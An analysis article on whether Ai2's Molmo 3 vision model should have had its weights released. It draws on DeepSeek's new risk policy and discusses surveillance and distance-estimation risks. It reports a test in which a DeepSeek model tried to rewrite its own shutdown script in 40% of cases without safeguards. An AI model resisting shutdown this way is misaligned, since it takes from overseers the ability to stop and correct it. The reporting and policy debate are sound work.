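On the day Molmo 3 came out, DeepSeek set out the case for withholding some models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The summary keeps DeepSeek's commitment to open weights for much the same reasons as Ai2 gives, including that outsiders can inspect the models. But DeepSeek will now approve online service and downloadable weights separately, so a model could be safe enough to offer online but not to release for download.

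Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears*, calls this "a major reversal", which overstates it. The policy has three levels of risk, and the highest consists of four "red lines": cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and AI that escapes human control.

ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with filters on. The two channels differ because those filters run on the provider's side, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. DeepSeek also can't take the downloaded copies back if a serious problem emerges later.

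At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption immediately (The News International, *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify*, 2026). A downloadable model that could find weaknesses in widely used encryption would give every attacker that ability before most organisations had time to switch.

But withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence or study its flaws, and it leaves the developer to judge its own product. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what a particular model lets people do that they can't already do with existing models.

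### Which concerns apply to Molmo 3

DeepSeek plans to compare each new model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models. The first comparison is a good test for Molmo 3. On the four red lines, Molmo 3 adds almost nothing, because any knowledge it has of chemistry or hacking comes mostly from Qwen3-8B, which anyone could already download.

Surveillance is a more realistic concern. Software that detects and follows people has been freely available for years, but a VLM can also search by description. A user could ask it to mark "the woman with the green rucksack" without training a detector for rucksacks. Molmo 2 did far better than SAM 3 on Ai2's benchmark for tracking from written descriptions, so the Molmo models probably make this kind of search easier.

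But Molmo 2 has been open for a year, and Molmo 3 seems to add little here. It is slightly worse on long video and probably still handles crowds poorly. Its limits wouldn't stop a determined user, who could write a script to work through a day of footage from one camera in 1,350 clips of 64 seconds each, but the same script would run with Molmo 2.

For weapons, the new ability to judge distance could matter more, since Molmo 3 is better at it than the other models in Ai2's comparison. It is still imprecise, and Ai2's depth test accepts any estimate between 80 and 125 metres for something 100 metres away. Armies have far more accurate laser rangefinders, so the main beneficiaries would be groups with cheap drones and no such equipment, which would also be the least likely to follow the Responsible Use Guidelines.

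On this evidence, Ai2 seems right to have released the weights. Withholding them would have denied researchers the best open tool for measuring distances by description, while people who want to track others could still have used Molmo 2 and SAM 3. Restrictions on tracking itself, such as privacy law, would better protect the woman with the rucksack because they apply whichever model someone uses.
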